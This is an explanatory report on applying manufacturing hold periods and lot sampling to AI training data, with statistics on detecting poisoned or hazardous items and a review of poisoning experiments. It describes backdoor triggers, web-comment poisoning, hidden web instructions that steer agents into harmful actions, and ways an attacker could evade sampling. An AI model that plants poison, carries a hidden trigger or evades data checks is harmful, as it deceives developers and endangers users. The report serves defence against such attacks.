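# Hold periods and lot testing for AI training data

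## How training data arrives and what a hold and a lot test would do

A hold period and a lot test are two checks that an AI developer could make on training data before using it. Both come from manufacturing. When a factory receives a tank of solvent, staff set it aside, test a few samples, and accept or refuse the whole delivery based on the results before using it. Medicine makers are required to do this. For an AI developer, the delivery is a body of text, code, images or worked examples. Someone may have tampered with it, or it may contain material that no model should learn from.

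Most of the models discussed here are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Fine-tuning follows, using smaller and more carefully chosen datasets. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. There is interest in checking data before pretraining because repairs afterwards are expensive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a developer who discovers poisoned pretraining data may have to train the model again from scratch.

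### The streams of data

Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a rule that developers publish a summary of what they trained on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the top brackets on the official form, so the true totals could be much higher. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, gives the same brackets for text and images. Neither company breaks down its total by source.

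Other developers disclose no more. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, an Irish research group that grades the summaries, reports that most developers name the web archive Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the websites it crawls. By early December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and judged that 46 more models should have one, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. Public figures on volume are therefore good for web crawls but almost nonexistent for other data.

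A web crawl is a collection of pages saved by a program that follows links from one page to the next. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes its crawls for free. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a typical one, with 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered between 7 and 20 August and put online on 24 August. About a third of the addresses, 0.7 billion, were new to the archive. Common Crawl released ten archives of roughly two billion pages each between January and October 2026. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, and Wikipedia supplies 0.067%, by Graf and colleagues' count. Developers also run their own crawlers, over years rather than in monthly editions. Anthropic's ClaudeBot gathered pages for Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026.

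Licensed and purchased collections fill gaps in the open web. OpenAI lists partners' archives and private datasets, and Anthropic also lists physical texts it acquired. These collections presumably arrive when their contracts specify, either all at once or in instalments.

People also write examples to order. OpenAI and its vendors worked with experienced professionals on samples of real office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers, engaged through data work platforms, who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. These deliveries are much smaller than a web crawl. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied the training of agents, which are models that act by clicking through websites or calling software tools. Developers train agents on traces, step-by-step records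 of what an agent saw and did, which they buy from vendors, commission from annotators or record from a stronger "teacher" model. The training sets in the paper's experiments had about 4,000 to 54,000 samples.

User data accumulates every day. OpenAI uses conversations in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for training unless the user has opted out. Anthropic uses chats and coding sessions when a user sends feedback, such as by pressing the thumbs-up button, or otherwise agrees. It may also use data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with the Gemini apps as training data.

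Models write a growing share of training data. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for Astra. Developers can generate such data on demand, so how fast it arrives depends on how much they choose to spend.

The last stream consists of reinforcement-learning tasks. A task might be a programming problem and the tests that a correct solution must pass. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions problem-solving and theorem-proving data for reinforcement learning.

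### What a developer can freeze

A hold and a lot test both require data to be in lots, which are fixed bodies of data that the developer accepts or rejects as a whole. Some data streams already arrive in lots and others have to be divided into them, but part of the training signal is generated only during training.

| Stream | A natural lot | What the developer can freeze beforehand |
|---|---|---|
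| Web crawl | One monthly archive | Everything |
| Licensed collection | One delivery | Everything |
| Contractor-written examples | One delivery, or one week's work | Everything |
| User data | All records between two dates | Everything, ratings included |
| Model-generated data | One batch of output | Everything, if the batch precedes the training run |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | One set of tasks with its scoring rules | Tasks and scoring rules, but not the model's attempts or the scores |

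The last row matters more as reinforcement learning grows. A model may attempt each task many times, and each attempt, with its score, changes the model that makes the next attempt. Holding those records for a month would mean stopping the run for a month. When another model does the scoring, it also produces its judgements during the run. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was the first model it had trained with other models in a significant supervising role, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

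Agent traces are an intermediate case because a developer can freeze them once the teacher model has finished, but cannot freeze the live websites the teacher visits. Boisvert and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in a web page can make the teacher perform a harmful action, which then enters the training set as a demonstration to copy. A lot test would have to catch that action in the finished trace.

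Some data also arrives shortly before release. OpenAI collected part of Astra's data as late as 6 August 2026 and released the model 28 days later, on 3 September. A 30-day hold would have kept that data in quarantine until 5 September, two days after the launch. OpenAI's crawler had stopped collecting for Astra in May, so the August data may well have come from one of the smaller streams. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 23 July 2026 with some data from the same month. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, came out in November 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so a hold of several months on its pretraining data need not have delayed the release.

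### Poison, backdoors and hazardous content

A poisoned document is one that someone has planted or altered to change how the trained model behaves. For example, someone might post a comment under a news article, worded as a question and answer, that recommends Citroën over Renault, hoping that a crawler will collect it and a future chatbot will repeat the recommendation. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the crawled pages they scanned, and simulated replacing real comments with short planted texts and running the usual text extraction and quality filters. They estimated that an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training set, but an attacker can automate the attempts. People have already tried something similar. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in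 public code repositories that fed the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase, a random string or a piece of web page code that human visitors never see. For example, a shopping agent might always buy what its user asks for but, on pages containing a certain hidden tag, also send the user's details to a stranger's server. Boisvert and colleagues describe this as a switch between two policies. For any observation *o*, the agent follows its normal policy if the trigger *t* is absent from *o* and a malicious policy if *t* is present. Ordinary testing covers only the normal policy unless a tester happens to include the trigger. Some poisoned data has no trigger. The Citroën comment, for example, is meant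 to bias the model's answers all the time.

Hazardous content is material that is unlawful to hold or that teaches a model dangerous skills, whether or not anyone planted it. Child sexual abuse material, which Google says it may filter out, is the clearest example of unlawful material. A working protocol for growing a dangerous pathogen would be an example of material that teaches dangerous skills, even if it appeared in a legitimate journal.

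### One delivery, step by step

Suppose a developer downloads the August 2026 crawl on 24 August. Engineers copy the crawl's 100,000 archive files into storage that nobody can edit and compute a hash of each, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. They also record the lot's provenance, which is where each page came from, when, and who has handled it since. Just before training, they compute the hashes again. If the hashes match, the model will train on the same files the inspectors examined.

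The lot then goes into quarantine. With a 30-day hold, the earliest release date is 23 September. Because a new crawl arrives every month, the developer always has about one crawl waiting, or about three with a 90-day hold. After the initial wait, the developer gets as much data as it would without a hold, but the data is older.

Next, a random-number generator picks the sample, say 10,000 pages. The draw has to come after the freeze, because a supplier who could predict it could keep bad items out of the sample. Inspecting towards the end of the hold makes sense, because the inspectors know the most by then. A person, a specialised classifier or a language model examines each page, and any of them will miss some bad items and flag some harmless ones. Sensitivity is the probability of flagging a bad item, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging a harmless one. At a false-alarm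 rate of 1%, a clean sample of 10,000 pages still produces about 100 flags for somebody to resolve.

The developer then compares the number of confirmed bad items in the sample with the acceptance number, the most a sample may contain for the lot to pass. If the count is at or below that number, the lot goes to training. If it is higher, the developer either rejects the lot or orders full screening, the inspection of every item.

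Developers already run quick automated checks on all their data. OpenAI lists automated filters, keyword rules, hash-matching against known material and classifiers among the measures it may use against illegal content. A lot test adds something only if the inspectors can recognise what those filters miss, for example by having an expert or a strong model read each sampled page carefully. Some of the automated checks also have to run before the hold. A developer cannot reasonably keep child abuse images in quarantine for a month while waiting to draw a sample, so it should match every item against known images at intake.

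### Raising an alarm and removing the bad items

A sample of 10,000 pages from the August crawl includes one in every 214,000 pages. If a million of the crawl's pages were bad, the sample would contain about five of them. An inspector who recognised all five would be right to flag the lot, but removing them would leave almost all the bad pages in it.

After the test detects bad pages, the developer still has to remove them. Rejecting the lot removes every bad page but also discards about 2.1 billion good ones. Screening every page keeps the good ones but misses some of the bad. At a sensitivity of 90%, it would leave 100,000 of the million bad pages. If the five pages that triggered the alarm share a phrase or a web host, the developer can save work by searching the whole lot for it. This is hardly a problem with a contractor's delivery of 4,000 samples, because someone can read them all.

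How useful an alarm is depends on the threat. A crawl of two billion pages almost certainly contains some hazardous content, so an alarm for it adds little information. Rejecting every lot with hazardous content would mean rejecting almost every crawl that large, so the only useful response is to remove the content. An alarm for poisoned data is more useful because it points to an adversary. The developer can then drop the vendor, recheck earlier deliveries from the same source and test the model for the behaviour the poison was meant to cause.

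### Waiting and sampling

Inspecting a sample can reveal only problems that an inspector already knows how to recognise, and only in the items drawn. A hold gives other people time to discover more. The owner of a hacked website may notice the intrusion, a data vendor may disclose a breach, Wikipedia's editors may revert a false edit that the crawler had already copied, or a researcher may publish the trigger phrase of a new attack. The held documents don't change during this time, so the hold helps only if the developer checks the lot again using new information, such as updated blocklists, the live version of a page, or an improved classifier. Neither waiting nor inspection offers much protection against an attacker whom nobody notices and whose text looks ordinary.

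Suppose a developer holds a lot of *N* items, *D* of them bad, for *T* days, inspects *n* random items with a method of known sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and releases the lot if no more than *c* of those prove bad. Whether the procedure is worth having depends on how likely the bad lot is to fail, how often a clean one would fail too, how much the inspection would cost, and how much later the data would reach training. The answers depend heavily on *D*. Banerjee and Aarne expect small amounts of poison to become harder to find by sampling as datasets grow, and they cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. In the August crawl, 250 documents would be one page in 8.6 million.

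## The statistics of sampling a lot, by chance and against an adversary

The arithmetic of lot testing comes from the telephone industry. In the 1920s the Bell System, which ran most American telephones, used small parts in huge numbers, and examining every one was expensive. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how few parts an inspector could examine while protecting whoever received the lot. Their *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) gave the theory, and their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) added tables that inspectors could use without doing the mathematics. The American Society for Quality's biography *Harold F. Dodge* quotes Dodge on the "great pressures to save money" behind the work.

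Dodge and Romig meant their tables for cases where the buyer could tolerate a few bad parts in an accepted lot. If a characteristic was vital and inspecting every part was feasible, they thought sampling might be the wrong choice. The US military later sampled bullets because testing every one would have left none to ship, as NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains. Reading a document doesn't destroy it, so an AI developer can always screen every document if it is willing to pay for the work.

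### Consumer's risk and producer's risk

Suppose a factory delivers parts in lots of 1,000. The buyer decides that a lot with 3% bad parts, or 30 of them, should usually fail. Dodge and Romig call this share the lot tolerance. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot that is exactly this bad, which Dodge and Romig set at 10%. Many plans meet this requirement. The inspector could examine 75 parts and accept the lot only if all are good, or examine 170 and allow up to two bad ones.

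To choose between the plans, Dodge and Romig looked at the factory's ordinary output, which in their example is 0.45% defective. The producer's risk is the chance that an ordinary lot fails through bad luck. When a lot fails, the inspector examines all the remaining parts, so a high producer's risk means much more inspection.

| Parts in sample | Acceptance number | Producer's risk | Average parts inspected per lot |
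|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 210 | 3 | 1.6% | 223 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The plan with the smallest sample needs the most work, because more than a quarter of ordinary lots fail and the inspector must then check the other 925 parts. The plan that needs the least work has a sample of 170 and an acceptance number of two.

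Later practice ties the producer's risk to an acceptable quality limit, which the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines as the agreed maximum share of bad items in a lot. The buyer can then set a high chance of accepting a lot at that limit and a low chance of accepting one at the lot tolerance, and solve for the sample size and acceptance number that fit both. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* gives this as one of the two usual methods; the other is to look the plan up in a table.

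Both points lie on the operating characteristic curve. With 170 parts and an acceptance number of two, a lot with 0.45% bad parts has a 96% chance of acceptance. The chance falls to about 77% at 1% bad parts, 31% at 2%, 10% at 3% and under 1% at 5%. A perfect curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the lot tolerance, but only a faultless inspection of the whole lot could achieve that. Passing the test doesn't show that a lot is clean, since a lot with 20 bad parts passes nearly a third of the time.

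Dodge and Romig also wanted each lot to come from a single source and be made under the same conditions. One contractor's weekly delivery comes close, but a crawl of 40 million web hosts does not.

### Ways to inspect less

In double sampling, the inspector takes a first sample and draws a second only if the result is unclear. In one of Dodge and Romig's examples, the lot passes at once if the first sample has no more than one bad part and fails at once if it has more than seven. Otherwise the inspector draws again, and the lot passes if the two samples together have no more than seven bad parts. Dodge and Romig found that this usually saved more than 10% of the inspection work and sometimes as much as 50%, although the trouble of fetching a second sample could cancel the gain. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini,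 2025) describes sequential sampling, in which the inspector examines items one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence either way. This should suit stored data because fetching one more document takes almost no effort.

Skip-lot plans save more by leaving some lots untested. Boarnet and Powell studied them for US Army ammunition in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (2025). In one common version, inspectors test every lot until, for example, six in a row have passed, and then test each new lot with a probability of 10%. After a failure, they go back to testing every lot. In simulations with steadily good quality, there were no bad lots, and the plan cut testing by 87%. When quality was acceptable on average but varied erratically, inspectors accepted 80% of the bad lots, compared with 30% when they tested every lot.

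A malicious data supplier could deliberately cause the bad case by sending clean lots until the developer starts skipping inspections. Two-stage plans from ISO (2022), the international standards body, have a similar weakness because they allow smaller samples when the inspector has more prior trust. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020) offers plans for isolated lots, where rules for switching between stricter and lighter inspection do not apply. These plans are a better model for data that an outsider may have tampered with, because a clean record is weak evidence of what an attacker will do next.

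In rectifying inspection, inspectors check every part in a failed lot and replace the bad ones. This limits the average share of bad parts that get through, however bad the incoming lots are. Good lots contain few bad parts, and very bad lots nearly always fail and get cleaned, so the share is highest for lots in between. For lots of 1,000, a sample of 145 and an acceptance number of one, Dodge and Romig put the limit at 0.5%, reached when about 1.1% of incoming parts are bad.

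The ceiling holds only if screening catches every defect, and it applies to an average over many lots. An average of 0.5% would not reassure a developer worried about a few hundred poisoned documents, because 0.5% of a two-billion-page crawl is ten million pages. Dodge and Romig also valued the pressure that failed lots put on the manufacturer to find the cause of the defects. A data vendor can respond to that pressure, but nobody can do so for the open web.

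### Finding at least one bad item

Even one confirmed poisoned document suggests an attacker, so a test for poison should have an acceptance number of zero. Medicine makers' sterility tests follow the same rule.

The chance of detection is easy to derive. Suppose a lot has *N* items, *k* of them bad (*D* above), and the inspector draws *n* at random, a fraction *f* = *n*/*N*. Take the bad items one at a time. The first escapes the sample with probability 1 − f. If it does, all *n* draws came from the other *N* − 1 items, so the second bad item escapes with a slightly lower probability, and so on. The exact chance that all of them escape is

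(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1).

As long as *k* is small compared with the number of items left unsampled, every term is close to 1 − f. The chance of finding at least one bad item is then about

1 − (1 − f)^k.

The approximation slightly understates the chance of detection, so it errs on the safe side. If the developer will tolerate a miss probability of β, setting (1 − f)^k equal to β gives

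f = 1 − β^(1/k).

The lot's size *N* has dropped out. For a miss probability of 5%, the formula gives these samples:

| Bad items in the lot | Fraction to inspect | Sample from a lot of 10,000 | Sample from a lot of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 | 950,000 |
| 10 | 25.9% | about 2,590 | about 259,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | about 296 | about 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 30 | about 2,990 |

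An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as informative for a large country as for a small one because it measures a share. Sampling a lot works the same way when the number of bad items grows with the lot. If 1% of the items are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the lot has 100,000 items or 100 million. But if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, they make up a smaller share of a larger lot, and the inspector has to check proportionally more items to have the same chance of finding one.

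### Inspectors who miss things

Dodge and Romig assumed that the inspector never overlooks a defect. Maisano and colleagues point out that traditional theory and standards still make this assumption, even though modest error rates can change the results considerably. Suppose a share *p* of items is bad, and the inspector has sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *a*. By Maisano and colleagues' formula, the share of items that the inspector will call bad is

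sp + a(1 − p).

In the factory example, an inspector who recognises only 70% of bad parts would accept the lot with 3% bad parts about 30% of the time, instead of 10%. An inspector who recognises every bad part but also flags 1% of good ones would reject about 45% of ordinary lots, instead of 4%. Rechecking each flagged part before counting it prevents these extra rejections.

In a zero-acceptance test with rechecking, the inspector catches a bad item only by both drawing it and recognising it, which has probability *fs*. The chance of detecting at least one of *k* bad items becomes

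1 − (1 − fs)^k.

The fraction to inspect rises to (1 − β^(1/k))/s. If this exceeds one, no sample is large enough. For example, with five bad items and a sensitivity of 40%, even screening every item has only a 92% chance of finding any.

This formula assumes that misses are independent. But the documents in one attack may well share a design, so that an inspector who fails to recognise one will fail to recognise them all. Suppose a lot contains 100 poisoned documents, the developer inspects 10% of the lot, and sensitivity averages 50%. If misses are independent, the chance of detection is above 99%. If the inspector always recognises half of all attack designs and never recognises the other half, the chance is 50%, and inspecting the whole lot would not improve it.

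More generally, let *q* be the probability that the inspector can recognise the attack's design at all. The chance of detection is then

q × [1 − (1 − fs)^k],

where *s* is now the sensitivity to recognisable designs. It can never exceed *q*. Once the sample is large enough to bring the chance close to *q*, the developer should spend any further money on better inspection.

Adding inspectors helps only if they miss different things. Maisano and colleagues found that a majority vote among several inspectors works well even when each makes a moderate to high number of errors. Marking an item as bad after a single objection is far too strict unless errors are rare. Their model assumes that the inspectors err independently, but three copies of the same classifier would make the same mistakes, and different language models trained on similar text may share many of them.

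### An attacker who chooses how many items to plant

Ordinary defects occur by accident, but an attacker can plan around the inspection. For this reason, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish quality control from inspection games. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources checking whether someone is obeying rules that they have an incentive to break. Applications include arms control, tax audits and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014).

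Nuclear safeguards are a close parallel to poisoned data. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the operator of a nuclear plant has not diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. They can't measure every container, so they compare a random sample with the operator's records. The agency's statistical manual, IAEA (1982), gives the number of containers to check as

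n = N(1 − β^(x/M)),

where *x* is the amount of material in each container and *M* is the amount whose loss the inspectors want to detect. An operator who empties containers has to empty *M*/*x* of them to obtain that amount, so this is the zero-acceptance formula with *k* = *M*/*x*. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. The operator would have to empty 75 containers, and the inspectors need to check 470. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the IAEA's approximation asks for at most three more items than an exact calculation in all the cases that matter for safeguards.

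The IAEA can set *M* by deciding how much missing material would be significant. A developer would need experiments to find the smallest number of documents that could change a model's behaviour as the attacker wants.

Each additional bad item multiplies the attacker's chance of escaping by 1 − fs, so the attacker should add no more of them than the attack needs. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* likewise models a plant operator as emptying as few containers as possible. Jaech and Donoho (1989) note in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that the IAEA's formula assumes all containers hold the same amount, and that this is generally untrue to some extent. An operator who picks the fullest containers can empty fewer of them. Similarly, a poisoner might prefer a document that the developer will show the model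 several times during training.

The operator could also take a little from many containers, so that a crude test would not detect the loss. To catch this, the IAEA manual adds a more precise measurement on a smaller sample. Suppose the crude test misses the removal of up to a fifth of a container's contents. An operator who stays within that limit has to tamper with 375 containers to collect 1,500 kg, and 96 precise measurements are enough for a 95% chance of detection. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* extends the idea to any number of methods that differ in accuracy and cost.

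A developer could do the same by screening a large sample with a classifier that uses little compute and having experts read a small sample. But the small sample is enough only if subtle poisoned documents are less effective, so that the attacker has to plant more of them. Someone diverting uranium always faces this trade-off, because taking less from each container means opening more containers to get the same amount. The trade-off isn't guaranteed for text, where a subtle document could be as effective as a blatant one.

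### An attacker who spreads items over several lots

Splitting the bad items between lots does not help the attacker if the developer inspects the same fraction of every lot and treats a find in any of them as detection. With *k*₁ bad items in one lot and *k*₂ in another, the chance that all of them escape is

(1 − f)^k₁ × (1 − f)^k₂ = (1 − f)^(k₁ + k₂),

the same as if they were together. The IAEA manual shows this for a plant with seven groups of containers and three ways of taking 1,500 kg from them. The inspectors would miss the loss in one of the groups 90% of the time, but their chance of missing it everywhere stays between 4.3% and 4.9%.

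An acceptance number above zero removes this protection. Under the factory plan, which samples 170 parts per lot and has an acceptance number of two, a lot with 30 bad parts has a 10% chance of passing. If an attacker spreads those 30 parts over ten lots, three in each, a lot fails only if all three of its bad parts land in the sample. All ten lots then pass about 95% of the time. With a sample of 75 parts per lot and an acceptance number of zero, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting all 30 bad parts through, whether they are in one lot or spread over ten.

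Spreading poisoned examples across lots also helps the attacker if the developer has already trained on the early lots when a later one fails. With a hold period, several lots are in quarantine at once, so if one fails, the developer can recheck the others before training on any of them.

### A secret draw and a public plan

All the formulas so far assume that the attacker can't predict which items the inspector will draw. If the attacker can, the chance of detection falls to zero, however large the sample. Dodge and Romig suggested numbering the parts, mixing chips with the same numbers in a bowl and drawing some out. A computer's random-number generator also works, provided that no outsider can guess its starting value. The developer should keep its classifier private too, because an attacker who can test drafts against it can keep rewriting a poisoned document until it passes.

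The sampling plan can be public. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, discuss inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the other party will then choose to obey the rules.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an attacker gains *G* from a successful attack, loses *L* if the developer detects it, and gets nothing by staying honest. If the probability of detection is *P*, the attack is worth

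(1 − P)G − PL

on average. This is negative when *P* is greater than G/(G + L). A contractor who stands to lose four times as much as the attack would bring in should therefore give up once *P* passes 20%. Someone posting anonymous comments has almost nothing to lose, so *P* would have to be close to 100% to deter them. A modest sampling rate could therefore deter a contractor's staff, provided that the developer can trace a bad item to the person who wrote it, but it would hardly affect strangers on the web.

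### Where to look more closely

Inspectors should use a higher sampling rate for items that can do more damage. This result comes from a game theory analysis in the IAEA manual. The operator picks the containers that are safest to tamper with, and the inspectors divide their sample to make the operator's best option as poor as possible. If every check takes the same effort, they should divide the sample among groups of containers in proportion to the total material in each group. In the manual's example, they check about 3.9% of the containers that hold 20 kg, 1% of those that hold 5 kg and 0.1% of those that hold 0.43 kg. The operator then runs about the same risk for each kilogram taken, whichever containers it comes from.

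Sampling distrusted sources more heavily is harder to get right, since an attacker may move to the sources the developer trusts. Suppose a developer has two sources of 10,000 documents each and can inspect 1,000 documents in total, and an attacker needs to plant ten. If the developer inspects 5% of each source, it has a 40% chance of catching at least one planted document, whichever source the attacker uses. If it inspects 9% of the source it distrusts and 1% of the one it trusts, the chance is 61% in the distrusted source and 10% in the trusted one. An attacker with access to both will choose the trusted source. The uneven split is better if outsiders can't reach the trusted source, perhaps because the developer's own staff wrote it. Even then, the developer should sample some of it in case it is wrong about who can reach it.

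### Clusters and lot boundaries

Bad items often come in clusters, such as pages from one hacked website. Clustering doesn't affect the formulas if the inspector draws individual items at random from the whole lot, but it matters a great deal if the inspector draws whole files to save effort. Suppose a lot of a million documents consists of 1,000 files with 1,000 documents each, and 100 of the documents are bad. A random sample of 30,000 documents, or 3% of the lot, has a 95% chance of including a bad one. A random sample of 30 whole files contains the same number of documents. It has about the same chance of including a bad one if the bad documents are in 100 different files, but only a 3% chance if they are all in one file.

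Whoever sets the boundaries of a lot can also affect the result. Suppose the developer inspects 500 items from each lot, and a supplier has hidden 50 bad items in a lot of 10,000. The sample has a 92% chance of including at least one bad item. If the supplier merges that lot with nine clean ones, the same 500 items come from 100,000, and the chance falls to 22%. The developer could prevent this by inspecting a fixed fraction of every lot or by setting the boundaries itself.

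When a fixed fraction of every lot is sampled, lot size no longer affects the overall chance of detection, but it still affects what happens after the developer finds a bad item. If each lot comes from one source and a short period, a failure narrows down where the bad items came from, and the developer has less good data to discard or screen.

### Inspecting everything or nothing

The manufacturing-quality statistician W. Edwards Deming thought that acceptance sampling was usually a waste of money. According to Baudin (2017), a manufacturing consultant, Deming complained that it guarantees some customers will receive defective products. He proposed comparing the share of bad items with a break-even point, the cost of inspecting one item divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing when the share is below that point and everything when it is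 above.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even point was a defect rate of 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all, wasting nearly $18 for every 60 circuits. A department store paid $0.25 to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so its break-even point was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should have checked every one.

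Leaving an item uninspected costs, on average, the share of bad items multiplied by the damage each does. If that is more than the cost of inspecting it, the same is true for every item. Inspecting half the items costs something between inspecting all of them and inspecting none, so it can't be the cheapest choice.

The rule assumes that the share of bad items is known and stable, that a later test will reveal any bad part that gets through, and that the costs of separate items add up. Deming still wanted occasional checks to confirm that the supplier's process was stable.

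Hazardous content that nobody planted fits these assumptions fairly well, except that later tests may not reveal what got through. Its share of a crawl probably changes slowly, and each additional item plausibly adds a little more harm. Under Deming's rule, a developer should run a classifier on every page if doing so costs less per page than the harm it prevents. Having experts read every page would probably cost more than the harm it prevents.

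Poisoning breaks these assumptions because the attacker decides how many items are bad, and a few may do no harm while slightly more plant a backdoor. Finding one bad item can also lead the developer to the rest, so sampling can be worth more than just removing the bad items in the sample. Partial inspection can therefore cost less overall than inspecting everything or nothing.

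## Experiments on how much poisoned data changes a model

The formulas for lot testing need a value for *k*, the number of bad items in the lot. For poison, *k* should be the smallest number of poisoned items that is enough to change the model. Researchers have tried to measure this number by training models on data they poisoned themselves.

The main dispute is whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. If it needs 0.1% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the attacker has to plant 10 billion tokens. Few attackers could do that, and a sample of a few thousand documents would probably reveal the attack. But if 250 documents are enough, one person could write them, and the same sample would almost certainly miss them all.

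### Measuring poison as a share

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison in pretraining data still affects a model after its developer has turned it into a chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers, and preference training trains it to favour the better of two answers.

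Three of the four attacks measurably affected the finished chatbots. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another made it repeat its prompt, which could contain private information. The third had no trigger and biased the model towards a chosen product or a false claim, such as California being larger than Texas. The fourth attack aimed to make the model obey harmful requests after a trigger, but the chatbots were no less safe than clean ones. The trigger still changed their output, often into incoherent text.

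For the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller shares, down to 0.0001%. The attack clearly worked at 0.001% (about a million tokens) and above. Every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so the answer determines whether attacks get harder as models grow.

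### A nearly constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave larger models more clean data but the same number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

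The backdoor again produced gibberish after a trigger. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and recorded how much the output rose in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The team did not test any number of documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold for this backdoor could be anywhere in that range.

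The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

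In further experiments, the team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success tracked the number of poisoned sequences the model had read. They also started from three points in Pythia's original training, the last of which came after four times as much clean data as the first. A batch is the group of sequences a model reads before each adjustment of its parameters, and four batches of pure poison were enough to plant the backdoor from each starting point.

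Four of Pythia's batches contain about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250. But when poison filled more of each batch, the model needed more of it in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that this is because learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments. An attacker who posts poison on the web does not have to spread it across batches deliberately, because documents scattered through a huge crawl will mostly land in different batches.

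These counts include only documents that end up in the training data. Graf and colleagues estimate that each attempt to insert text through a web comment has a 0.13% chance of success, so getting 250 texts into a training set this way would take about 190,000 attempts.

### Counts in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results. With *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the model obeys a harmful request containing the trigger with a probability of about

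0.86 × n^(−0.86^k).

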